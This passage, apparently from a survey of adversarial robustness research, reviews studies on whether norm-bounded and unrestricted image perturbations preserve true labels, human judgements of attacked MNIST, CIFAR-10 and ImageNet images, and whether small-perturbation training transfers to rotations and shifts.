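The last two steps remove changes that don't help turn the 8 into a 3, and halve the size of the perturbation on average. The ℓ∞ attack is simpler. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards it by up to ε. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel that should become white reaches 0.4 and a white pixel that should become black falls to 0.6, so the old stroke is still slightly brighter than the new one. At ε = 0.3, the gap is twice as large (0.7 against 0.3), so the old digit is easier to see.

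Neither attack consults a model. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, 50 for each norm, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one:

| Images | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
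| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 attacks changed an average of 26 pixels, about 3% of the image. Mądry and colleagues had used the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for their MNIST network, but perturbations within that budget could change the true label of about a quarter of the digits. The success rates are minimum estimates of how often a label-changing perturbation exists, since a better attack or a more patient artist might find more. At 0.4, the jump from 37% to 88% shows how much the automated attack missed.

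### More robust models agreed with people less

For the images that people had relabelled, Tramèr and colleagues checked how often several models gave the new label. Three of them were an undefended network, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method at 0.3, and Binary-ABS, a defence that first turns every pixel black or white:

| Relabelled images | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
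|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The order is reversed under the conventional measure, which uses the original labels. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 92% for the adversarially trained network and 77% for Binary-ABS. The models agreed with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller perturbation is less likely to change a model's answer. The undefended network was also wrong on two thirds of the relabelled images at 0.3, so robustness training worsened an existing weakness. The table uses at most 100 automatically generated images per attack, and far fewer for ℓ∞, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

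In a larger experiment with many training budgets, models trained with a higher ℓ∞ budget also agreed with people less often on the invariance examples. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on examples made at 0.3 and above, so a cautious training budget doesn't fully protect a model from becoming too insensitive to larger perturbations. Conventional robustness, by contrast, does not extend beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4.

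### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Certified robustness does not solve this problem. An MNIST model trained by another group had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On 100 images altered automatically at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% of the images (Tramèr and colleagues report both 60% and 63%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

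The proof behind the certificate is correct. For 87% of test images, it shows that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4

where y is the label of the original image x. The true label of x′ does not appear in this statement. If x is a 3 and some x′ within the budget is a 5 to everyone who looks at it, the certificate guarantees that the model will call it a 3. Reading 87% as accuracy under attack requires the further assumption that O(x′) = y, which no calculation on the network can establish.

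The small certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was trained with the same method. Its proof also depends on the assumption that a small perturbation keeps the true label unchanged, but this assumption is much safer at the network's bound of 8/255.

### Why ordinary test data hides the problem

A model can ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still read almost every test digit correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which the true label is the sign of the first input value, x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second value, x₂, is always 1 or −1. Outside the dataset, x₂ is almost unrelated to the label, but in a cleaned-up dataset its sign might match the label 95% of the time.

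A model that uses only x₂ is 95% accurate on the dataset, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its output. But a perturbation of just over 0.5 can change the true label. For example, moving the input from (0.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1) changes the true label from positive to negative, while the model still outputs "positive".

MNIST has been tidied similarly. Its digits are centred and straightened, and nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8. Changes of 0.4 in the ℓ∞ norm hardly affect this number, because they rarely carry a pixel across 0.5. However, people don't recognise an 8 by the amount of ink. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4. Rounding every pixel to black or white makes the two images identical.

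More varied training data should make such clues less useful. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before attacking them in training, and the resulting models agreed with people more often. However, the models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Training on invariance examples

If adversarial training can teach a model to ignore small changes, perhaps invariance examples can teach it which changes to notice. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST. They made 500 invariance examples for training with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and had ten people label them. For testing they used 100 PGD examples at 0.3 and the 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand:

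| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on PGD examples | Agreement with people on invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind of example after the other made the network forget much of its resistance to PGD. Training on both at once gave a better compromise, though the network still agreed with people less than an ordinary one did. To compare the options, Rauter and colleagues suppose that a share ψ of all attacks uses invariance examples and the rest use PGD. The average accuracy under attack is then

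ψ × (agreement on invariance examples) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy on PGD examples)

Training on both at once is best when ψ is between 43% and 90%. PGD training alone is better below that range, and ordinary training is better above it.

The results depended heavily on human labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's labels instead, the PGD-trained network's agreement on invariance examples fell to 28.0%, and an ordinary network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9%. Needing human labels is a serious obstacle for larger datasets. The experiment was also small, and accuracy fluctuated during training, so the figures in the table depend on when training stopped.

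### Larger budgets on photographs

MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten and thirteen times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs. The MNIST results therefore prove that a perturbation within a norm bound can change the true label, but not that this happens at the budgets most researchers now use.

Tramèr and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs in which a moderate ℓ2 change replaces the object. A change of size 19 turns a goldfinch into a pineapple, and one of size 22 turns a hermit crab into a strawberry. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size is invisible. A model whose prediction stays the same under every ℓ2 change of this size would be unaffected by the noise, but it would also give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch.

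These changes are far larger than any standard budget. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so the fairest comparison is with ImageNet's ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 length of at most about 6.1 on a 224 × 224 image. The pineapple example required a change three times that long.

Small objects are the main risk. Suppose an attacker repaints a patch of 37 × 37 pixels, less than 3% of the photograph, and changes each colour value in it by 0.3. The ℓ2 size is

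0.3 × √(37 × 37 × 3) ≈ 19

which is enough to replace a small bird. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could not make the same change to even one full pixel.

The ℓ∞ examples that Tramèr and colleagues collected from other researchers also exceed the standard budgets. On ImageNet, a patterned perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual limit, can make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of 32/255 can blend one class into another, and some researchers had tried to train models to resist every perturbation of that size. Perturbations of about 25/255 had already misled most participants in a study by Sharif and colleagues.

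### People's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack against their best model on all 10,000 test images and kept the 2,629 attacked images that it misclassified. Three team members labelled each image and rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, which can interpret images, served as a fourth judge. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

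The judges' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and everyone's fell by at least 21%. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of its four judges gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most judges gave the same wrong answer as the model. One horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

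Unlike in an invariance example, the model changed its answer along with the people when the horse came to look like a dog, and the benchmark counted this as an error. Scoring all such images by the majority's answer would raise the model's score from 73.71% to about 76.5%. Leaving out all 727 invalid images instead would raise it to 79.49%.

The study also gives an estimate of how well people would do on the benchmark:

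- The model classified 7,371 attacked images correctly. Assume that people would too.
- On the other 2,629, the three people were right about 1,675 times on average.
- Human accuracy is then (7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000, or about 90.46% before rounding.

The highest meaningful robust accuracy at this budget is therefore probably between 90% and 93%. The upper figure is the share of images left after removing the 727 invalid ones. A model that scored close to 100% would have to answer "horse" for pictures in which people see a dog, so the last few points would measure insensitivity to visible changes rather than skill. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to the results of many training runs. These predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. That is remarkably close to the human estimate, but the formulas extrapolate far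 beyond any model trained so far.

The 90% figure could be wrong in either direction. Nobody showed people the 7,371 images that the model got right, which would include any invariance examples, because the model keeps the original label on those. If there are many, the true ceiling is lower. It could also be higher, because the results imply that the three people mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions too. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. Three colleagues are also a small sample.

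The number of invalid images also depends on the model being attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made against robust networks misled people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. Fooling a robust network often requires adding something that looks like another animal, while faint noise that leaves the true label unchanged can be enough to fool a weak one. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" should therefore be invalid images, and for this model the share is already 28%.

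The same problem may affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after they apply the ten-step attack they use in training, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Adversarial training would still label the image "horse". They give only this preliminary example, so nobody knows how common such images are or how much they affect the trained model.

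### The best robust accuracy by late 2026

Models have not yet reached the estimated human level. In April 2026, the model from Bartoldson and colleagues' paper still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking with 73.71% robust accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the leader, based on its score before a stronger attack lowered it.

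In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy, 76.63%, at the same budget in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a shared rhythm. They first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify images. They used no adversarial examples in training. Without the prediction stage, robust accuracy was 64.98%.

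This result is not directly comparable with those on the RobustBench leaderboard, which excludes randomised models. The oscillators start in a random state each time, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. They also ran attacks that need no gradients from the network, among other tests, to check that the randomness was not simply making attacks fail. Raising the dimension of each oscillator from two to four improved clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy.

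Both figures are about 14 to 17 points below the human estimate. Invalid images cannot explain that gap, because the estimate already allows for them. So at 8/255, failures of the label assumption distort the score but do not cause most of the errors.

### Which budgets are safe

A single label-changing perturbation is enough to break the assumption for a given image. What matters for a benchmark is how many images have one, and whether attacks find it. The evidence differs widely between datasets and budgets:

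| Images | Budget | Does the true label stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 8-bit image | ℓ∞ below 1/255 | Yes, since ordinary storage discards such differences |
| MNIST | ℓ0, about 25 pixels | No for at least 55% of digits |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | No for about a quarter of digits |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.4 | No for most digits |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Mostly, but an attack on a robust model made about 7% of images invalid |
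| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 25/255 or more | Often not |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Not tested on people in these studies |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Not tested on people in these studies |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, about 20 | No for some small objects |

The ImageNet ℓ∞ budget is the most important gap, because researchers increasingly rely on it. Its limit per value is half that of CIFAR-10, which should make label changes rarer, but the photographs have 49 times as many values, which gives an attacker more room to draw a faint but recognisable shape. Robust ImageNet models may not classify such shapes as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used a GAN to make images designed to make pairs of these models disagree, and each of four models matched people's choice between two labels only about half the time.

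## Do large transformations keep the label and look unmodified?

The success rate of an attack without a norm bound is hard to interpret without knowing whether people still see the same object. If the attacker also needs the change to go unnoticed, people must take the result for an ordinary photograph. An image can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. People still recognize a cat with bright red fur as a cat, but they can tell that the image was altered. If a generative model turns the cat into a convincing dog, the image can pass for an ordinary photograph, but it no longer shows a cat.

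### Five kinds of spurious success

A counted success is spurious if it does not show that the attack made the model err on a valid image. Large changes can produce spurious successes in at least five ways, and each has a control that would catch it:

| What happened | Control |
|---|---|
| The object changed class | People label the altered image |
| The image became ambiguous or unrecognisable | People label it and may answer "unsure" or "none of these" |
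| A second valid class entered the scene | Start from single-object images, and count the added class as a failed attack |
| The generator's own artefacts caused the error | Run the same generator with the attack switched off |
| The model had already misclassified the original | Start only from images that the model gets right |

Human judges catch both changed and unrecognisable objects if they don't have to pick a class. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, ask judges whether the image still shows the original class, with "Unsure" as a possible answer, and separately how realistic it looks. They treat a high share of "Unsure" answers as a sign that the images may make no sense even to people. Judges should also label some unaltered images, because people make mistakes on those too.

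A second object is harder to detect this way because the first one is still in the picture. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but Fazlija and colleagues show examples that fit two, such as a teddy bear in a cradle or a starfish with a sea anemone. If a model switches from "cradle" to "teddy bear", its new answer is also correct. They therefore kept only photographs with exactly one ImageNet object, according to labels that other researchers had reassessed. This also removed photographs with no ImageNet object and reduced the validation set from 50,000 images to 39,394.

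Even if an image starts with a single object, an attack can add another. Song, Go and Jung count the added class as a failed attack, but this works only if the editing instruction names that class. An image editor can also add things the instruction doesn't mention, and only a judge who lists everything in the picture would notice them.

Generative models rarely copy an image perfectly, so a classifier may misclassify the copy before any attack begins. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator, including a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a latent code and then reconstructs it. The classifier, VGG19, has an accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet, but it recognised only 14 of 100 teddy bears reconstructed by the VAE. An attack that used this VAE and counted every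 misclassification as a success would have a success rate of 86% on these images without any search. With the diffusion model, the figure would be 13% for teddy bears and 27% for pizzas. Maryam and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking only the generated images that the classifier got right.

Not all attack papers do this. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, attack a photograph by changing a latent code for its fine detail. Their success rate is the share of 1,000 randomly selected photographs that the model misclassifies afterwards, and it includes any that the model had misclassified before. If the model is wrong on a share a of the originals and stays wrong on them, a headline rate of s corresponds to a corrected rate of

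(s − a) / (1 − a)

If *a* is 25%, a headline rate of 60% falls to 47%, but the 99.9% that Xiang and colleagues report against VGG19 hardly changes. They give no figure for photographs passed through the encoder and decoder without an attack, so artefacts from that process could account for some of the remaining errors.

An error caused by artefacts may still be a real fault in the classifier, because the classifier should recognise the reconstructed teddy bear if people can. But the evaluator can't attribute that error to the attack's search.

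### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model gives wrong answers on 160 of 200 attacked photographs, so the attack's designers report a success rate of 80%. An evaluator then applies the controls one after another.

| Check | Successes removed | Successes left | Photographs in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (headline figure) | 0 | 160 | 200 |
| Model already wrong on the original | 30 | 130 | 170 |
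| Model wrong on the unattacked reconstruction | 20 | 110 | 150 |
| Model named a second object that is really there | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| People saw a different class | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| People saw no clear object | 15 | 60 | 150 |

The success rate falls to 60/150, or 40%. The total excludes photographs that the model got wrong without an attack, because they cannot show whether the search works. Photographs for which the attack produced an image that does not count stay in the total as failures, because the attack had a fair chance of succeeding on them.

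The corrections can also change which attack looks better. Suppose a second attack uses the same photographs and generator and has a headline rate of 60%, but never damages or adds an object. Removing the same 50 photographs leaves 70 successes out of 150, or 47%.

### How often people still see the original class

Much of the evidence on label changes comes from software testing, where engineers generate images to find a classifier's mistakes. Maryam and colleagues used a method that resembles an unrestricted attack on a latent space. It starts from a correctly classified image and makes 25 variants of its latent code. It keeps the ten that bring the classifier closest to an error, then combines and randomly changes them to make new variants. It repeats this until the classifier gives a wrong answer, for up to 250 rounds.

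They tried two step sizes. With the larger one, the search found a wrong answer for 1,104 of 1,108 starting images. Two people then judged each image, choosing a class or rejecting it as invalid, and 364 people took part across the whole study. The table shows how many of these 1,104 images the judges confirmed as still belonging to the original class:

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
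| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The headline success rate of 99.6% thus falls to 33%, or 363 confirmed successes out of 1,104. This is a minimum, because an image counted as a success only if both judges agreed it was valid, and small, blurred house numbers are hard to read even when unaltered.

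The differences between rows make sense because a few strokes can turn one digit into another, whereas a pizza with different toppings is still a pizza. The diffusion model did badly on digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on colour pictures. Larger steps through the latent space did not consistently make label changes more common.

The search also had few constraints to keep the object in its intended class. The GAN received a class label and the diffusion model received a text prompt, but nothing penalised an image that had started to look like another class. The 2018 GAN attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues included such a penalty, and people confirmed the intended class for a much larger share of its images, though the attack used different networks.

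Automatic checks for strange-looking images cannot replace human labels. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five generators, using two programs that flag images unlike a classifier's training data and asking 220 people to judge the results. Both programs accepted every image that one generator, Sinvad, made by altering house-number images of a 5. People recognised 90% of these images as house numbers, but only 9% of the recognisable ones still showed a 5. The programs cannot detect this change of label because a clear picture of a 1 resembles the training data as closely as a clear picture of a 5 does.

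Evaluators also need to check the images that the classifier gets wrong. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that edits images with language and diffusion models. In a random sample of 300 edited images, people found that 299 had kept their label. Among the images that the classifier got wrong, however, they judged only 82.7% to be valid. An edit that damages the object is more likely to cause an error, so damaged images are more common among the successful attacks than in the method's output as a whole. A human study of randomly chosen outputs can therefore overestimate how many successful attacks are valid.

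The generator's settings also matter. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports on truncation, a GAN-style setting that keeps latent codes closer to the average and so makes the images more typical. On MNIST, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 images (44%) without truncation and 80% at the best setting. Truncation also reduced the number of starting codes needed, from 42 per accepted image without it to about 11 per accepted pair (161 codes for 15 pairs) in a version that adjusted the setting as it went. The samples are very small, but they suggest that restricting the search can help when only valid images count.

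The same loss of labels occurs in text. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) starts with a language model that paraphrases sentences and trains it to fool a classifier. In a small human check, the original paraphraser preserved the label every time, while the trained attacker did so 59% of the time. The original paraphraser serves as a baseline, like the unattacked one in the first table, and the comparison suggests that the attack training, rather than the paraphrasing, caused the loss. The paper also warns that these rates depend on the instructions and how strict the judges are, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

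### The SCOOTER study

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example starts from a photograph x with exactly one correct label, which the model f gets right. Someone alters it by a method that no ℓp norm on the pixels limits. The result x′ counts if it meets three conditions:

- Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give x′ is the same as for x.
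- Attack success: f(x′) is not that label.
- Imperceptibility: when people rate how real images look, the average for altered images is within a tolerance Δ of the average for originals.

The starting assumptions rule out photographs that the model already misclassifies or that have several valid labels. To meet the imperceptibility condition, an altered image only has to look as real as the original ImageNet pictures, many of which are old, badly lit or low in resolution.

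They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. From the single-object photographs, they picked up to five per class that this model classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters, borders and similar flaws, which left 2,966 photographs. They criticise an older contest dataset, which attack papers often use, because some of its pictures look modified and because a model may misclassify some of the originals, so that the attack gets credit for errors it didn't cause.

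Six attacks were applied to all 2,966 photographs. SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. A separate group of 50 to 74 people rated each attack, 346 people in all. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 originals and 50 successful adversarial images, one at a time in random order, along with six attention checks. The five-point scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real").

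| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The ratings of the real photographs differ between rows because each group saw a different mixture of images. People who rated AdvPP and ACA images trusted the real photographs less than the other groups did, and took about 23 minutes rather than 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a further sign that the changes made by these two attacks were harder to spot.

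Newer attacks did not always produce more realistic images. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, got a higher average rating than every attack except AdvPP, though ACA's gap to the real photographs was slightly smaller. Attacks with higher success rates generally produced less realistic images (rank correlation −0.83), although six attacks are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers see no correlation between fooling the model and fooling people.

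A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, fits the same pattern. It makes images that fool a group of other models, in the hope that the images will fool the target too. Its images got almost the same average rating as AdvPP's, −0.52, but it succeeded on only 3.6% of the photographs.

### What the equivalence test can show

An ordinary significance test asks whether two averages differ. If it finds no difference, the averages may be equal or the study may have been too small. To show that altered images look as real as originals, Fazlija and colleagues needed a test that can support similarity. They used the "two one-sided tests" procedure. Let D be the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones. The altered images pass only if the data reject both of these claims at the 5% level:

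- D is below −0.2.
- D is above 0.2.

The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. For each of the three colour attacks, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the experiment with the widest spread, that average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92. The choice of participants alone might therefore produce a difference of roughly 0.2.

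All six attacks failed the test of whether altered images look as real as the originals to within 0.2 points. The data easily rejected the hypothesis that altered images look more real by over 0.2 points, but did not reject the hypothesis that the originals do (p = 1.000 for every attack).

The gaps are large enough to show a real difference. The smallest of the six is 1.1 points on a scale that spans 4, more than five times the 0.2 margin. Failing the equivalence test would not prove a difference by itself, since a study with too few participants would also fail. But a p-value so close to 1 means that the same test run in the opposite direction, to show that the gap exceeds 0.2, would give a p-value close to zero. AdvPP would have failed the equivalence test even with a margin of a full point.

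The result is strong evidence that people can notice these attacks, at least when they are looking for changes. Participants were told that the study was about images modified by AI, were trained to spot edits, and saw a set of images of which half were altered, so they were more suspicious than someone scrolling through a website. The instructions also counted greyscale pictures and social-media filters as "modified", so a low rating does not mean that an image would look out of place online. However, participants never saw an altered image next to its original, which made the changes harder to spot.

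The choice of target model may also have affected the results. AdvPP fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5% of photographs in its designers' test, against 8.1% here at the same strength setting, though the different photographs could explain part of that drop. SemanticAdv widens its colour shifts until the model makes a mistake, so it should make larger changes against a robust model. Fazlija and colleagues found the colours from cAdv and Natural Color Fool more obvious than in those attacks' original papers. They suggest that the robust target may be the reason, or that the original papers had picked flattering examples.

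To check whether the finding was specific to the robust model they attacked, they ran the altered images through four ordinary networks. How real an image looked had almost no relation to how many of these networks it fooled, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. This does not answer the question about larger changes, because all of the images came from attacks on the robust model. Attacks on an ordinary network might produce images that look more natural.

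The study's biggest gap is that participants judged whether an image was modified but never said what it showed, so the study did not test the semantic preservation condition of its own definition. This matters most for ACA, which tends to draw the main object abstractly. Of the ACA images that people rated, 53% also fooled all four ordinary networks. This could mean ACA exploits a weakness common to all the networks, or that the object was no longer clear to anyone. Asking the same participants to name the object could have settled this.

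### Automated scores and human ratings

Many attack papers support their claims about image quality with automated scores instead of human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues computed eight such scores for the six attacks. For each score, the best attack got 5 points and the worst got 0, so the highest possible total was 40:

| Attack | Rank by human rating of altered images | Points from automated scores |
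|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1 | 17 |
| SemanticAdv | 2 | 21 |
| ACA | 3 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | 4 | 21 |
| cAdv | 5 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 6 | 31 |

The attack that people found most obvious got far better automated scores than the others, and two of the three that people found most realistic scored worst. The researchers call this order almost the direct opposite of the human one, but SemanticAdv came second or joint second on both lists, and the rank correlation is about −0.55.

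Sample size may partly explain the reversal. One of the scores, the Fréchet distance, summarises how a neural network represents a whole set of images and compares the summary for altered images with the one for real photographs. Estimates of this distance tend to be too high for small sets. The two attacks with the worst distances, AdvPP and SemanticAdv, produced 241 and about 420 successful images. Natural Color Fool, which had the best distance, produced about 2,700. A fairer comparison would use the same number of images from each attack.

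Scores for individual images avoid that problem, but they also did poorly. The researchers tested 15 formulas that compare an altered image with its original, including LPIPS and SSIM. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, whose rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. Noise in the ratings must explain some of this, since the rated Natural Color Fool images averaged fewer than two ratings each. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the correlation was still only 0.10.

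These results weaken any claim of naturalness that rests on automated scores alone, including Song, Go and Jung's claim about their instruction-based attack. LPIPS did much better in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, but those used it to rank whole attacks by how noticeable their changes were, which is easier than predicting which of one attack's images will look real.

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the participants' instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and between 89% and 95% of the images from SemanticAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack as modified. It rated only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's as modified, and its average rating for AdvPP's images was positive, while people's was negative. Checking a full set of 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a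 human study. The check is a cheap way to reject attacks that make obvious changes, but passing it is only weak evidence that people would notice nothing. Newer models may do better.

### Attackers who do not need to hide their changes

People noticed the strange colours in Natural Color Fool's images, but the attack still changed a robust network's prediction on 92% of the photographs. Fazlija and colleagues' definition excludes these images because the change is visible. The contest rules that Brown and colleagues proposed would allow odd colours as long as every judge could clearly see the object.

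The right standard depends on the attacker. A low realism rating doesn't stop attackers who can succeed with visible changes, as many phishers do. A low rating matters more to someone who wants a chatbot to misjudge a picture that looks normal to the user.

Most attackers who start from an existing image need to preserve its content. Whether people still recognise the object matters more to them than whether the image looks unmodified. The six attacks in the SCOOTER study still need to be tested for whether people recognise the object.

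## Does robustness to small perturbations protect against large changes?

The choice between bounded and unbounded attacks would matter much less if training against small perturbations also protected models against rotations, new colours and generated images. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that this robustness did not seem to carry over. Later experiments found that some of it does, but how much depends heavily on the type of change.

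### What would count as transfer

A fair test compares two versions of a network, one trained on small norm-bounded perturbations and one trained without them, against an attack that neither saw in training. If the versions also differ in design or in the rest of their training data, those differences may explain the result.

The attack must be equally strong against both copies of the network, with the same limits on the change, the same access to the model and a search that works well on each. If the search gets stuck on one copy, that copy will look more robust than it is. Spurious successes should also be excluded. They are a bigger problem for the robust copy because an attack often has to change more of the picture to fool it.

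Small-norm training usually lowers clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy under attack. Suppose an ordinary network scores 90% on clean images and 45% under attack, while the robust copy scores 80% and 40%. The robust copy scores five points lower under attack, but both networks still correctly classify half of the images they got right without the attack. It helps to look at this share as well as raw accuracy.

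### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker chooses only the angle θ and the two shifts, so a program can try a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, or 775 combinations. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies all 775 transformed versions correctly.

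| Images | Training | Clean | One random change | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Against ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | Random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
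| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network far more vulnerable. Nearly all of the harm came from shifts, which alone cut its accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under attack rose from 3.0% to 7.5% with ℓ∞ training, which is still almost no protection. Engstrom and colleagues did not test an ℓ∞-trained network on ImageNet.

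Training on transformed images worked much better, although using random transformations barely helped on ImageNet and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. "Worst of ten" training, which tries ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, raised ImageNet accuracy under attack by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and take a majority vote. The best combination of the two methods reached 82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

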